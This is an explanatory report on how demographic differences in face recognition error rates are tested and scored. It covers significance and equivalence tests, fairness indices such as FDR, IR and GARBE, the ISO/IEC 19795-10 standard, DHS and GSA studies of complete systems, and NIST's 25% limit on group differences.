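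Schuckers and colleagues then applied the method to 13,160 people from MORPH, using a very loose threshold with an FMR of 10%. The overall FNMR was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 points, so they treated groups with FNMRs between 2.02% and 3.90% as no different from the average. White people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) were above this range, while people aged 17 to 30 (3.47%) were within it. But when they calculated a narrower interval for age alone, using ratios and a 90% level, the youngest group was above it. They advise testers to decide in advance whether to use one margin for all characteristics or a separate one for each.

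The MORPH example shows two weaknesses of the method. About 80% of the comparisons came from Black people, so the "overall" rate was mostly their rate, and white people's rate was more likely to stand out from it. A single margin also has to be wide enough for the smallest and most variable group, so a real but moderate difference in a large group can go undetected. A tester interested in one gap, such as the one between Black and white people, should compare those two groups directly and state that plan before seeing the data.

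The method covers only false non-matches, and Schuckers and colleagues say that false matches would need a more complicated bootstrap. If a test uses only matched impostor pairs and each person belongs to exactly one group, a tester could run the vertex bootstrap separately in each group and then apply steps 3 to 5 to the resulting FMRs.

### Evidence that groups are equal

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two groups have the same error rate. Suppose the true FNMRs are 1% and 2%, and a tester has 500 people in each group. The power is only about 25%, so about three in four such tests would find no significant difference. A typical result would be 5 errors in one group and 10 in the other. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, which is consistent with both no gap and a very large one.

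In their 2023 paper, Schuckers and colleagues define fairness as FNMRs that "are not statistically different" between groups. Under this definition, a system is more likely to pass a smaller test, which gives a developer who wants a favourable result a reason to recruit fewer people. In their simulations, a group with an FNMR of up to 6.0% counted as equal in a test of 400 people, but the limit fell to 4.3% in a test of 1,200.

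A rule that calls an algorithm fair if all the groups' intervals overlap has the same weakness. A reader might apply it to NIST's 2019 report, which showed a 95% bootstrap interval for each group's FNMR. Small groups have wide intervals, which nearly always overlap. Two intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant. For example, if two groups' rates have the same standard error and differ by three times that amount, their 95% intervals overlap, but the z statistic is 2.1.

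To support a claim of equality, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses the largest acceptable gap, δ. The test then assumes that the true gap is at least δ, in one direction or the other, unless the data show otherwise. In the usual form, the tester calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the two rates and concludes that they are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. A test with too few people gives an interval too wide to fit between these limits, so the developer has a reason to recruit more.

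The number of people needed depends mainly on δ. If both groups have a true FNMR of 1%, 80% power requires about 6,800 people per group when δ is 0.5 percentage points and about 42,000 when δ is 0.2 points. For false matches, δ is more naturally a ratio. Showing that two equal FMRs differ by less than a factor of 1.5 requires about 104 expected false matches in each group, or about 104 million independent comparisons per group at an FMR of one in a million. With 50 groups, every group has to pass, so each needs even more people to give an algorithm with no gaps a good chance of passing overall.

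Schuckers and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that exact equality between groups is "unlikely, if not impossible", but both of their methods still start by assuming that the rates are equal. An equivalence test needs a value for δ, and there was no agreed value as of NIST's 2019 report. The tester also has to choose δ before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always pick a value just large enough for the algorithm to pass.

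## Scores that reduce group gaps to one number

Choosing a largest acceptable gap is harder when a test produces many error rates. With 50 groups, each algorithm has 50 false match rates and 50 false non-match rates, so a buyer can't easily compare ten algorithms. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several formulas that turn all of an algorithm's group error rates into one score. The arithmetic is simple, but different formulas often give different results for which of two algorithms is fairer.

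### Three formulas and one example

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in 2020. They objected that NIST's demographic report had discussed false matches and false non-matches separately, without considering the trade-off between them, and had used only one threshold. They call a system fair if all groups have the same FMR and the same FNMR at a shared threshold, within a small tolerance. FDR measures how far a system falls short of this:

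FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the evaluator cares about gaps in false matches. An FDR of 1 means no gaps, and 0 is the worst possible score.

In March 2021, scientists at NIST proposed the Inequity Rate (IR), which uses ratios instead of differences:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

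An IR of 1 means that there are no gaps, and the score has no upper limit.

The third measure, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), comes from Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and an average rate of x̄, it is

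G = n/(n − 1) × ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where the double sum runs over every ordered pair of groups. Without the factor n/(n − 1), the coefficient for three groups could never exceed two thirds. GARBE is the weighted average of the coefficients for the two errors:

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

Suppose a system has these error rates for three groups:

| Group | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
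| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| C | 10 in 100,000 | 3% |

With equal weights on the two errors (α = 0.5), the scores are:

FDR = 1 − (0.5 × 0.00009 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.99

IR = √(10 × 3) ≈ 5.5

GARBE = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.58

The FDR looks nearly perfect because the formula subtracts error rates, and the FMRs are much smaller than the FNMRs. The gap in FNMR is 2 percentage points, while the tenfold gap in FMR is only 0.009 points. If group C's FMR matched the other groups', FDR would rise only from 0.98996 to 0.99000. For the two gaps to count equally, α would have to be about 0.996.

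De Freitas Pereira and Marcel illustrated FDR with two synthetic systems, one fair and one unfair. At the loosest threshold they tried, the unfair system had FNMRs of 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.1% for its three groups, and its FDR was still 0.963. At the strictest threshold, the fair system had FNMRs between 46.9% and 48.4% and an FDR of 0.992. In the worked example, one group has ten times the false matches of the others, but the system's FDR is 0.990, about the same as the fair system's 0.992.

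The IR of 5.5 lies between the two ratios, 10 for FMR and 3 for FNMR. Removing the FMR gap would lower the IR to 1.7, and removing the FNMR gap would lower it to 3.2. But the IR would still be 5.5 if every error rate were a thousand times lower, even though few people would then notice the gaps.

GARBE measures how concentrated errors are in particular groups. If the three groups each made 100,000 impostor comparisons, group C would have 10 of the 12 false matches, which gives a coefficient of 0.75. If they also made equal numbers of genuine attempts, group C would have three fifths of the false non-matches, which gives 0.40. The average of the two coefficients, 0.58, is above the middle of the scale, but it does not show how many extra errors any group has.

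### Results for 126 algorithms

Howard's team was the first to try FDR or IR on a large set of real error rates. They needed both error rates for each group, at one threshold per algorithm, for many algorithms. They took these from charts of mugshot results for eight groups in an annex to NIST's 2019 report, copying the figures for all 126 algorithms into a spreadsheet by hand.

"Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms" judges each measure by three criteria. Gaps in false match rate and false non-match rate should both contribute to the score in an intuitive way when the weights are simple and the error rates are realistic. The scale should have recognisable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum. Testers should still be able to calculate the score when a group has no errors, which happens more often as they divide people into more groups.

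| Measure | Scores with equal weights | Intuitive contributions | Reference points | Works with zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | Over 95% between 0.9 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| IR | 2.4 to 26.4 | Yes | No | No |
| GARBE | 0.165 to 0.618 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The worked example shows why FDR failed. One algorithm had FNMRs from 1.29% to 6.54% across the groups and FMRs from 0.001% to about 0.05%. At equal weights, the fiftyfold difference in FMR moves FDR only about a hundredth as much as the fivefold difference in FNMR. For the typical algorithm, the FMR gap supplied half of FDR's shortfall from 1 only when α was 0.99 or more. An evaluator who set α to 0.9 out of strong concern about false matches would still have had a score that mostly measured false non-matches.

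IR avoided this problem because the FMR ratio (typically 40 to 50) and the FNMR ratio (typically 4 to 9) are closer in size. However, its scale has no upper limit. A buyer can judge an IR of 8 only by comparing it with the scores of other algorithms in the same study, because a study with different groups will have a different range. IR is also undefined if any group has no errors, because the denominator is then zero.

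GARBE met all three criteria, though Howard and colleagues had designed it to do so after seeing how the other two scores failed. None of the criteria requires a score to get worse when a group gets worse service, as a buyer might expect. A score can also be calculable but uninformative. If seven groups have no false matches and the eighth has one, the Gini coefficient for FMR is 1, the worst possible value, because of a single pair.

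A buyer might judge the worked example differently depending on which of these ranges they had. Its IR of 5.5 is towards the fair end of the 126 algorithms, while its GARBE of 0.58 is close to the unfair end. The comparison is rough, because the algorithms' scores covered eight groups and a worst-to-best ratio tends to grow with the number of groups, but it suggests that the scores mean little by themselves.

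Howard and colleagues warned that testers can lower a Gini score by merging groups. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the coefficient is 0.25, but combining the first two gives 10 and 10, and the coefficient falls to 0. Merging has a smaller effect when the score uses error rates instead of counts, but it can still lower the score. If groups B and C in the worked example are equally large and the tester combines them, keeping the same matched pairs, GARBE falls from 0.58 to 0.51 and IR falls from 5.5 to 3.3. Howard and colleagues therefore recommended that testers state the grouping variables and the size of each group.

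They also pointed out that a useless system can have equal error rates across groups. Software that rejects every pair has an FMR of 0 and an FNMR of 100% for everyone. A buyer therefore also needs a measure of accuracy, and the team suggested plotting it together with the fairness score. They kept only the 9 of 126 algorithms on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other algorithm was both more accurate and fairer. Among these, an algorithm from Didi Global had an overall FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, while one from Intellifusion had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37.

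Choosing the Intellifusion algorithm would result in 16 more rejections per 10,000 genuine attempts. Its lower GARBE could come from a smaller gap between groups in false matches, false non-matches or both, and the buyer would need each group's error rates to find out which. The method works well for discarding clearly inferior algorithms, provided that the buyer trusts GARBE to order them.

### Denominators, small counts and zeros

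NIST returned to the question in July 2022 with a draft for comment, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429). According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST added two criteria to Howard's three and found no measure that satisfied all five.

NIST scientists moved away from dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's. The best group has the fewest errors, so its rate is usually the least certain, and each chance error in that group changes the ratio. NIST's leading candidate measure instead divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which is the nth root of the product of the n rates. A geometric mean suits rates that differ by factors of ten or more, because a group at a tenth of the typical rate and a group at ten times the typical rate balance each other out. An arithmetic mean would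 be dominated by the highest rate, and the ratio could never exceed the number of groups.

The next table applies these options to the false match rates in the worked example, given in errors per 100,000, and then to the same rates with only one group's lowered.

| Score for FMR | Rates 1, 1, 10 | Rates 0.1, 1, 10 | Rates 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ÷ lowest | 10 | 100 | Undefined |
| Highest ÷ arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
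| Highest ÷ geometric mean | 4.6 | 10 | Undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

From left to right, one group has fewer false matches and no group has more, yet every score that can be computed gets worse. The geometric mean reduces the effect of a very low rate but does not remove it, and a single zero rate makes the mean zero. It does reduce the noise from small counts. Among 50 identical groups with about 30 false matches each, the ratio produced by chance alone falls from about 2.4 to about 1.4.

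A tester could replace a rate of zero with the upper limit from the rule of three, but the score would then depend on the size of the test. If one group has no false matches in a million independent comparisons, its limit is 0.3 per 100,000, and another group's rate of 10 per 100,000 is 33 times as high. If the first group still has no false matches in ten million comparisons, the ratio rises to 333 for the same algorithm.

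Ratios between groups' error rates can mislead when the rates are very low, even if testers can measure them, because a large ratio between two tiny rates matters little in practice. An algorithm with a near-zero rate for one group and a low rate for another can rank below an algorithm that is less accurate for both, and NIST considered how to avoid this. No ratio can prevent it alone, so reports have to show the error rates too.

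NIST's web page on demographic effects now lists the best and worst groups' FMRs for each algorithm, along with several summaries: the worst rate divided by the best, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean, the average distance of all the groups from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, and a Gini coefficient. A second table does the same for FNMR. The page also compares particular groups, such as people born in East Asia with people born in Eastern Europe, and women with men, which shows who has the higher rate.

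NIST does not combine the two errors, because their relative importance depends heavily on the application. Readers cannot properly combine them from these tables either, because IR, FDR and GARBE all need both errors at the same threshold. The false match table uses a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000, and the false non-match table uses a stricter one, set for an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

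A combined score would have hidden the difference between the two error rates in Corsight AI's July 2022 results. The algorithm's worst FNMR was 1.01 times the geometric mean, which is almost exact parity, but its worst FMR was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Applying the IR formula to these two ratios would give about 4.6, which is far from both. The company presented the results as progress against bias and emphasised equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups.

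### The international standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard on group differences, took four years to write. Work began in August 2020, and experts submitted more than 300 comments on the first four drafts. In November 2022, Vemury and Howard reported in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* that the drafters had not yet decided how to handle groups with no errors. Vemury and Howard also listed scores that combine the two kinds of error as "now deprecated".

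ISO/IEC published the standard in October 2024. Its difference and ratio measures compare two groups. For more than two, it offers the ratio of the highest error rate to the geometric mean, or the Gini coefficient. In both cases, testers calculate false positive and false negative differences separately. Scores that combine them appear only in an annex marked "informative", meaning it contains no requirements.

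*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested face verification by general-purpose AI models that accept images. It summarizes the standard as saying that testers should report differences and ratios in FMR and FNMR for each group, and it found that the standard prescribes no single fairness score. Linghu and colleagues likewise calculate one Gini coefficient for FMR and another for FNMR.

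The standard also calls for much of the context that Grother and colleagues had found missing from earlier work. Its reporting clauses cover the experiment's design, the intended application, the people tested, the threshold policy and the handling of exceptions. Other clauses cover uncertainty and sample size, failures to enrol or capture a face, the time each use takes, and continuous characteristics such as age or skin lightness. The standard's stated purpose is measurement and reporting, so evaluators still have to decide how large a gap is too large.

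### When a second group does worse

Researchers kept proposing single scores while the standard was being prepared. In *Sum of Group Error Differences*, Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) objected that FDR and IR use only the highest and lowest rates, so a system that serves one group badly can get the same score as one that serves several groups badly. They also objected that GARBE compares groups with one another but not with the system's overall error rate, and that it considers only impostors from the same group.

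Their replacement compares each group with the overall rates:

SED = |1 − FMR of the group / overall FMR| + |1 − FNMR of the group / overall FNMR|

The overall false match rate (FMR) includes pairs of people from different groups. The average of the groups' values gives a single score for the system. A group that does better than the overall rate adds to the total, just as a group that does worse does.

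The objection about middle groups is correct, but the replacement does not fully resolve it. If group B in the worked example were served as badly as group C, the FMRs would be 1, 10 and 10 in 100,000 and the FNMRs would be 1%, 3% and 3%. The table's values for the sum of differences assume that the groups are equally large and that people from different groups never match falsely.

| Score | Group C served badly | Groups B and C served badly | Apparent change |
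|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 0.99 | 0.99 | None |
| IR | 5.5 | 5.5 | None |
| Highest FMR ÷ geometric mean | 4.6 | 2.2 | Fairer |
| GARBE | 0.58 | 0.36 | Fairer |
| Average sum of differences | 2.87 | 2.76 | Slightly fairer |

Group B is worse off and no group is better off, but none of the scores in the table gets worse. GARBE falls by more than a third because errors are spread more evenly when two groups have the high rate. The ratio of the highest FMR to the geometric mean falls by more than half because the geometric mean rises towards the highest rate. These scores all measure inequality between groups, which can fall when a system treats more people badly.

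Elobaid and colleagues find the threshold at which each group's FMR equals its FNMR, then calculate their measure at the average of these thresholds. They consider it an advantage that evaluators don't have to choose an operating point. But owners of real systems almost always choose a much stricter threshold, where false matches are far rarer than false non-matches and the ratio between two groups' FMRs can be several times larger. Their evidence also comes from synthetic scores, which they generated so that one or more groups had up to 50 times the FMR of the best group. This is a good way to check how a formula responds to a known gap, but it provides little evidence of how much formulas differ in practice.

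### Long tails

Kotwal and Marcel had tried to avoid thresholds altogether in 2023. Their Distribution Fairness Index (DFI) compares the whole distribution of each group's scores with the average distribution. For K groups,

DFI = 1 − (1 / (K log₂K)) × Σ Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A DFI of 1 means that all the groups have the same distribution. An alternative version uses only the group that differs most.

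Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, found that DFI did not consistently reflect differences in error rates for highly accurate algorithms. They work at Veridas, a Spanish company that sells biometric systems, and at a university laboratory in Madrid. They give two likely reasons. Good algorithms make errors only in the far tail of each distribution, and the tails have little influence on a comparison of whole distributions. DFI also pools mated and non-mated scores, so one set of scores can hide a difference in the other.

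If the non-mated scores of two groups are distributed in the same way, except that 1 in 100,000 of one group's scores and 10 in 100,000 of the other's lie above the threshold, the tenfold difference in false matches lowers DFI only from 1 to about 0.99997. FDR has a similar weakness for a different reason.

The Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI) of Solano and colleagues keeps mated and non-mated scores apart and splits each distribution into a tail and a centre. In the version that worked best in their first tests, the tail is the most extreme 5% of scores, and the divergence there counts for 80% of the result. For the group that differs most,

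CEI = 1 − max(0.8 × tail divergence + 0.2 × centre divergence) / log₂K

A later version sets the split using the mean and standard deviation of the scores. In tests that included deliberately biased algorithms, the index detected differences that earlier measures missed.

Solano and colleagues prefer this to counting errors because a strict threshold leaves few errors to count, and bad photographs may have caused some of them. Their index uses many more pairs, but a 5% tail is still much broader than the region where false matches occur. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, only one in 5,000 pairs in that tail is a false match, so two groups could have similar 5% tails and quite different error rates. CEI may be useful to a developer looking for early signs of a gap, but an owner who has already set a threshold will learn more from the error rates at that threshold.

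### Different rankings of the same systems

The choice of score can easily decide a comparison. Suppose the buyer in the worked example also considers a second system, with FMRs of 1, 1 and 100 in 100,000 and FNMRs of 1%, 1% and 1.5%. The second system is fairer by FDR (0.997 against 0.990), much less fair by IR (12.2 against 5.5), and slightly fairer by GARBE (0.56 against 0.58). The buyer is choosing between a hundredfold gap in false matches and a tenfold gap in false matches with a threefold gap in rejections. A bank worried about impostors and an office worried about queues at the door could reasonably choose differently.

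In 2026, the testing firm Fime and researchers at the GREYC laboratory in Caen, France, examined such disagreements more systematically by comparing 19 measures under a range of realistic conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* explains that different measures can lead to different conclusions, and that the right measure depends on the type of bias an evaluator wants to assess. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) concludes that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. Fime sells testing services, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they need expert help to choose a measure, but the arithmetic of the formulas supports the same conclusion.

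*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) is much weaker evidence. It proposes an index of disagreement between measures and reports high values for two well-known networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people by the first letter of their names. The index also seems to count some agreement as disagreement, because the published formula ranks groups by the raw values, which gives a high accuracy and a low error rate opposite ranks. In the results that the paper presents as typical, accuracy and the two error rates all put the groups in the same order, with names from A to F best and names from S to Z worst. The formula still gives about 0.9 for these results, not far below the reported values of 1.0 to 1.1, so much of the apparent disagreement may come from the way it ranks groups.

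### Consequences for certification

Someone comparing algorithms can consider several scores, but a certifier has to decide whether a product passes. If the pass mark is set on one score, a product can pass because of weaknesses in that score's formula. A minimum FDR of 0.95 would have passed the deliberately unfair synthetic system at its loosest threshold, where one group's FNMR was about 70 times another's. A developer could meet a maximum GARBE or ratio by making the system less accurate for the groups it serves best, or by combining a badly served group with a larger one.

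A certifier can avoid the worst of this by setting limits on the error rates themselves, such as a maximum FMR and a maximum FNMR for each group at the threshold the product will use. Making group B worse can then never help a product pass. Groups can still differ below the limits, and one could have a tenth of another's errors while both pass. A certifier who objects to that could add a maximum ratio between groups, as long as a product that exceeds either limit still fails.

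Before the test, the certifier also has to fix details such as the groups, the pairs, the confidence level and the exact formula for any score. Even a named measure can have several versions. Howard and colleagues include the factor n/(n − 1) in the Gini coefficient, and Solano and colleagues leave it out. For the FMRs of 1, 1 and 10 in 100,000, the first version gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.50, so a product could fail a limit of 0.6 in one laboratory and pass it in another with identical results.

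All of these scores are calculated from completed comparisons, so they leave out cases where the camera fails to capture a usable picture. Sanon, Di Manno and colleagues point out in *Biases evaluation for biometric system certification* that bias can enter at any stage of a biometric system, so a certifier also needs to know how often these failures happen in each group.

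## Tests of complete systems and the rules that call for them

Someone who opens a bank account or applies for a benefit online often has to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software then judges whether the document is genuine, cuts out its portrait and compares it with the selfie. It also runs a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo or a screen. Any of these steps can reject a genuine applicant.

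NIST's figures come from technology evaluations, which run algorithms on stored images and so leave out anyone the camera failed to photograph. A scenario evaluation has volunteers use a complete system under simulated real-world conditions, so it counts these failures too. An invented example shows how much a stored-image test can miss. Each figure in the example is the share of genuine applicants who pass a step, out of those who reach it.

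| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable photographs | 98% | 95% |
| Document check | 95% | 92% |
| Liveness check | 99% | 97% |
| Face comparison | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| All four steps | 91.7% | 84.4% |

A technology evaluation would find an FNMR of 0.5% in both groups, but the complete system rejects 8.3% of group A and 15.6% of group B.

### Homeland Security's technology rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security has run scenario evaluations called Biometric Technology Rallies at a test facility in Maryland since 2018. Companies supply either cameras or matching algorithms, and the testers run the images from every camera through every algorithm. If most of the algorithms perform poorly on one camera's images, the camera is probably the cause.

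The 2020 Biometric Technology Rally tested combinations of six cameras and 13 algorithms on 582 volunteers from 60 countries, who walked up one at a time in a rough simulation of an airport. When volunteers wore masks, the median combination identified about 77% of them and the best 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The 2021 rally used five cameras, ten algorithms and 601 volunteers. One error in four occurred in matching, and most of the rest occurred when the camera took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. Cameras were again the main source of error in 2022, when volunteers came through in groups. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the best combination identified 97% of people in groups of two or four, in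 under two seconds each.

These are identification rates. The software searched a gallery for each volunteer, so the rates can't be used as an FNMR at a fixed threshold. They do measure how often a real camera, a real person and an algorithm together produced the right answer.

*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that the top systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. The median system missed the rally's target for volunteers with darker skin, and the worst had a 10% difference by skin tone. If that means 95% against 85%, and about 600 volunteers were split evenly by skin tone, the difference is roughly four standard errors. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, even in the worst of 50 combinations.

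Mated scores varied with measured skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black, but not among those who identified as white. *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (Nextgov/FCW, 2023) reports similar findings from 2022. Some systems had gaps by race, gender and skin tone, and some had trouble exposing darker skin correctly.

Part of the remedy is to change how manufacturers set up their cameras. They adjust colour by photographing a printed chart of known shades, and Vemury and Sirotin found that the usual charts cover human skin unevenly. The Monk scale ranges in lightness from 15 to 94, so it includes shades darker and lighter than any face they measured.

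### Selfies and identity documents

The department then tested remote checks in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, which had separate tracks for validating documents, matching a selfie to a document and detecting spoofs. The testers evaluated more than 3,000 combinations of systems. Vemury told reporters that only 5% of the combinations passed at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. This low share is less surprising because a combination fails a user if any one of its parts does.

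A successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025, tested 16 selfie-matching systems with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones (Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). Ten met all of the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some systems failed before comparing any faces, while cropping the portrait from the identity card. A test on stored images would miss this failure because its portraits are already cropped.

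The document checks did much worse. None of the seven systems in that track was robust. One met the target for rejecting fakes, and another met the target for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

Testing each part separately shows where a failure occurs, but not how the parts behave together or what happens when applicants use their own phones at home.

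### Five products and 3,991 people

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's Login.gov sign-in service, paid for a study testing complete systems across demographic groups. A 2024 paper by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues gives the preliminary results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, GSA recruited people across the United States and its territories through local outreach, social media and survey panels. The 3,991 people who finished the study reported their race or ethnicity, gender and age, and chose their skin tone from the Monk scale.

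Each participant used all five products in random order, each time photographing an identity card and taking a selfie on a personal phone. The platform hid the companies' branding as far as possible and did not tell participants whether they had passed. Fatima and colleagues gave the products animal names, and outsiders cannot match these to suppliers. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six possible suppliers from GSA's privacy assessment for the study: TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet.

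The study measured a false negative rate, the share of genuine applicants whom a product rejected for any reason. This is broader than an FNMR because it includes rejections caused by bad photographs, failed document checks and failed liveness checks. For each product, the team calculated one margin around the overall rate, using the bootstrap method that Schuckers and colleagues had developed for many groups at once. The team called a product inequitable for a characteristic if any group's rate fell outside the margin.

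| Product | False negative rate | Margin (points) | Range | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9–61.3% | None |

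Even the best product rejected one genuine applicant in ten. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, at least a third above its overall rate, and its rate was about as high for people who chose one of the four darkest Monk shades. Many people must belong to both groups, so these are hardly separate findings. Wombat's rejection rate for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders was below 9.7%, which the rule also counts as inequitable, though the gap favours them.

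Nobody knows yet which step caused these gaps. Three of the five products use face algorithms that NIST has tested, but Dingo's gap could come from the camera, the liveness check or the document reader. Fatima and colleagues left the breakdown by step to later work.

The study also didn't report how often the products accepted fraudsters. The team sent in some known fakes at random so that suppliers could not tune their products to approve everybody, but left the fakes out of the results. Readers therefore can't tell whether a product has a low rejection rate because it is lax.

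The paper covers only people who finished testing all five products. Those who gave up may have had more trouble with the technology, as Fatima and colleagues acknowledge, so the true rates are probably higher. If more people gave up in one group than in another, the measured gaps between groups could also be too large or too small.

### How a small sample earns a good verdict

Fatima and colleagues counted two products as equitable, evidently Marmot and Badger. Badger's range is 6.4% to 22.2%, so it would still have counted as equitable if it had rejected people in one group about three times as often as people in another (22% versus 7%).

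Badger and Wombat have almost the same overall error rate, but Badger's margin is 1.6 times as wide. A margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so Wombat's smallest groups probably had about 2.6 times as many people as Badger's. The team had removed some participants from the results of some products, which may explain the difference. Fatima and colleagues mention that Badger's error rate for the darkest skin tones, a group of 576 people before any removals, was close to its upper limit of 22.2%. With Wombat's margin, that limit would have been 19.2%, so Badger may well have passed only because it had less data.

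Hedgehog also has no group outside its range, so it is equitable under the written definition even though it rejects more than half of the people tested. The paper sensibly lists it as a poor performer. It gives Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1%, but 53.1 plus 8.2 is 61.3, so two digits were probably swapped. The mistake matters only if a group's rate lies between the two figures, but it is worth correcting because Hedgehog's rate for the darkest skin tones was also close to the upper limit.

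GSA says on its question-and-answer page about the study that enough people took part to exceed the statistical minimums for every group recruited, but Fatima and colleagues list the number of people per group as a limitation. In one answer, GSA promises the peer-reviewed report in 2024, and in another, in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The page contains no final results.

Small samples can make other systems look better than they are, too. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a test with 148 volunteers. The liveness check accepted every genuine selfie, and the department concluded that its service worked fairly across the groups tested. By the rule of three, no errors among 148 people is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%. For a group of 30 volunteers, the limit is about 10%.

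### What American rules require

US federal agencies must follow NIST's rules for identity checks. The final text of the fourth edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), came out in July 2025. When an organisation uses face verification to establish who an applicant is, the system must have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and an FNMR of 1 in 100 or better. (*Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data*, the subtitle of *Position* (2026), heads a paper that gives the second limit as 5%. That is the recommended figure for logging in, not for proving identity.)

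The system may perform no more than 25% worse for any group than for the population as a whole. In NIST's examples, if the overall FNMR is 0.6%, no group's may exceed 0.75%, and if the overall FMR is 1 in 10,000, no group's may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. The system must use one fixed threshold. Independent laboratories must test it periodically, following the ISO/IEC standard on group differences. The organisation must publish the results, at least in summary, and must also assess the technology in conditions close to those of actual use, with the kinds of people and devices it expects.

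This limit is hard to meet. In NIST's 2019 tests, women's FMRs were generally 2 to 5 times men's. Even at a factor of 2, the women's rate in a test with equal numbers of matched pairs of men and women is a third above the average, which is over the limit.

Testers must consider sex, age and skin tone "when these factors affect biometric performance". The list omits race and region of birth. Some of the largest gaps that NIST found in 2019 were between people born in Eastern Europe and in East Asia, many of whom have similar skin tones, so a test could follow the list and miss these gaps.

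How strict the rule is also depends on who is in the test, because a group's own errors raise the overall rate to which it is compared. Suppose there are two groups, and the worse-served one makes up a share w of the test. If its error rate is r₁ and the other group's is r₂, the rule requires

r₁ ≤ 1.25 × [w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂]

If the group with the higher error rate makes up a tenth of the test, it passes as long as its rate is at most 1.29 times the other group's. The limit rises to 1.67 times if the group makes up half the test. At four fifths or more, the inequality holds for any two rates, so the group cannot fail. When Schuckers and colleagues tested their method on MORPH, about four fifths of the comparisons were of Black people.

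NIST's examples use measured rates with no margin of error, which creates the opposite problem from GSA's rule. Suppose a system has a true FNMR of 0.6% for everyone, and one group has 1,000 people. The tester expects six errors in that group and the limit allows seven, but chance alone will produce eight or more about a quarter of the time. Telling 0.6% from 0.75% with 80% power takes about 47,000 people in each of two groups, more than ten times as many as GSA had in total.

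The next table applies the 25% rule to GSA's products. This is only an illustration, since the NIST limit covers the biometric comparison and GSA measured the whole process.

| Product | Overall rate | Highest group rate allowed by GSA's margin | Highest allowed by a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Badger | 14.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
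| Dingo | 15.8% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 61.3% | 66.4% |

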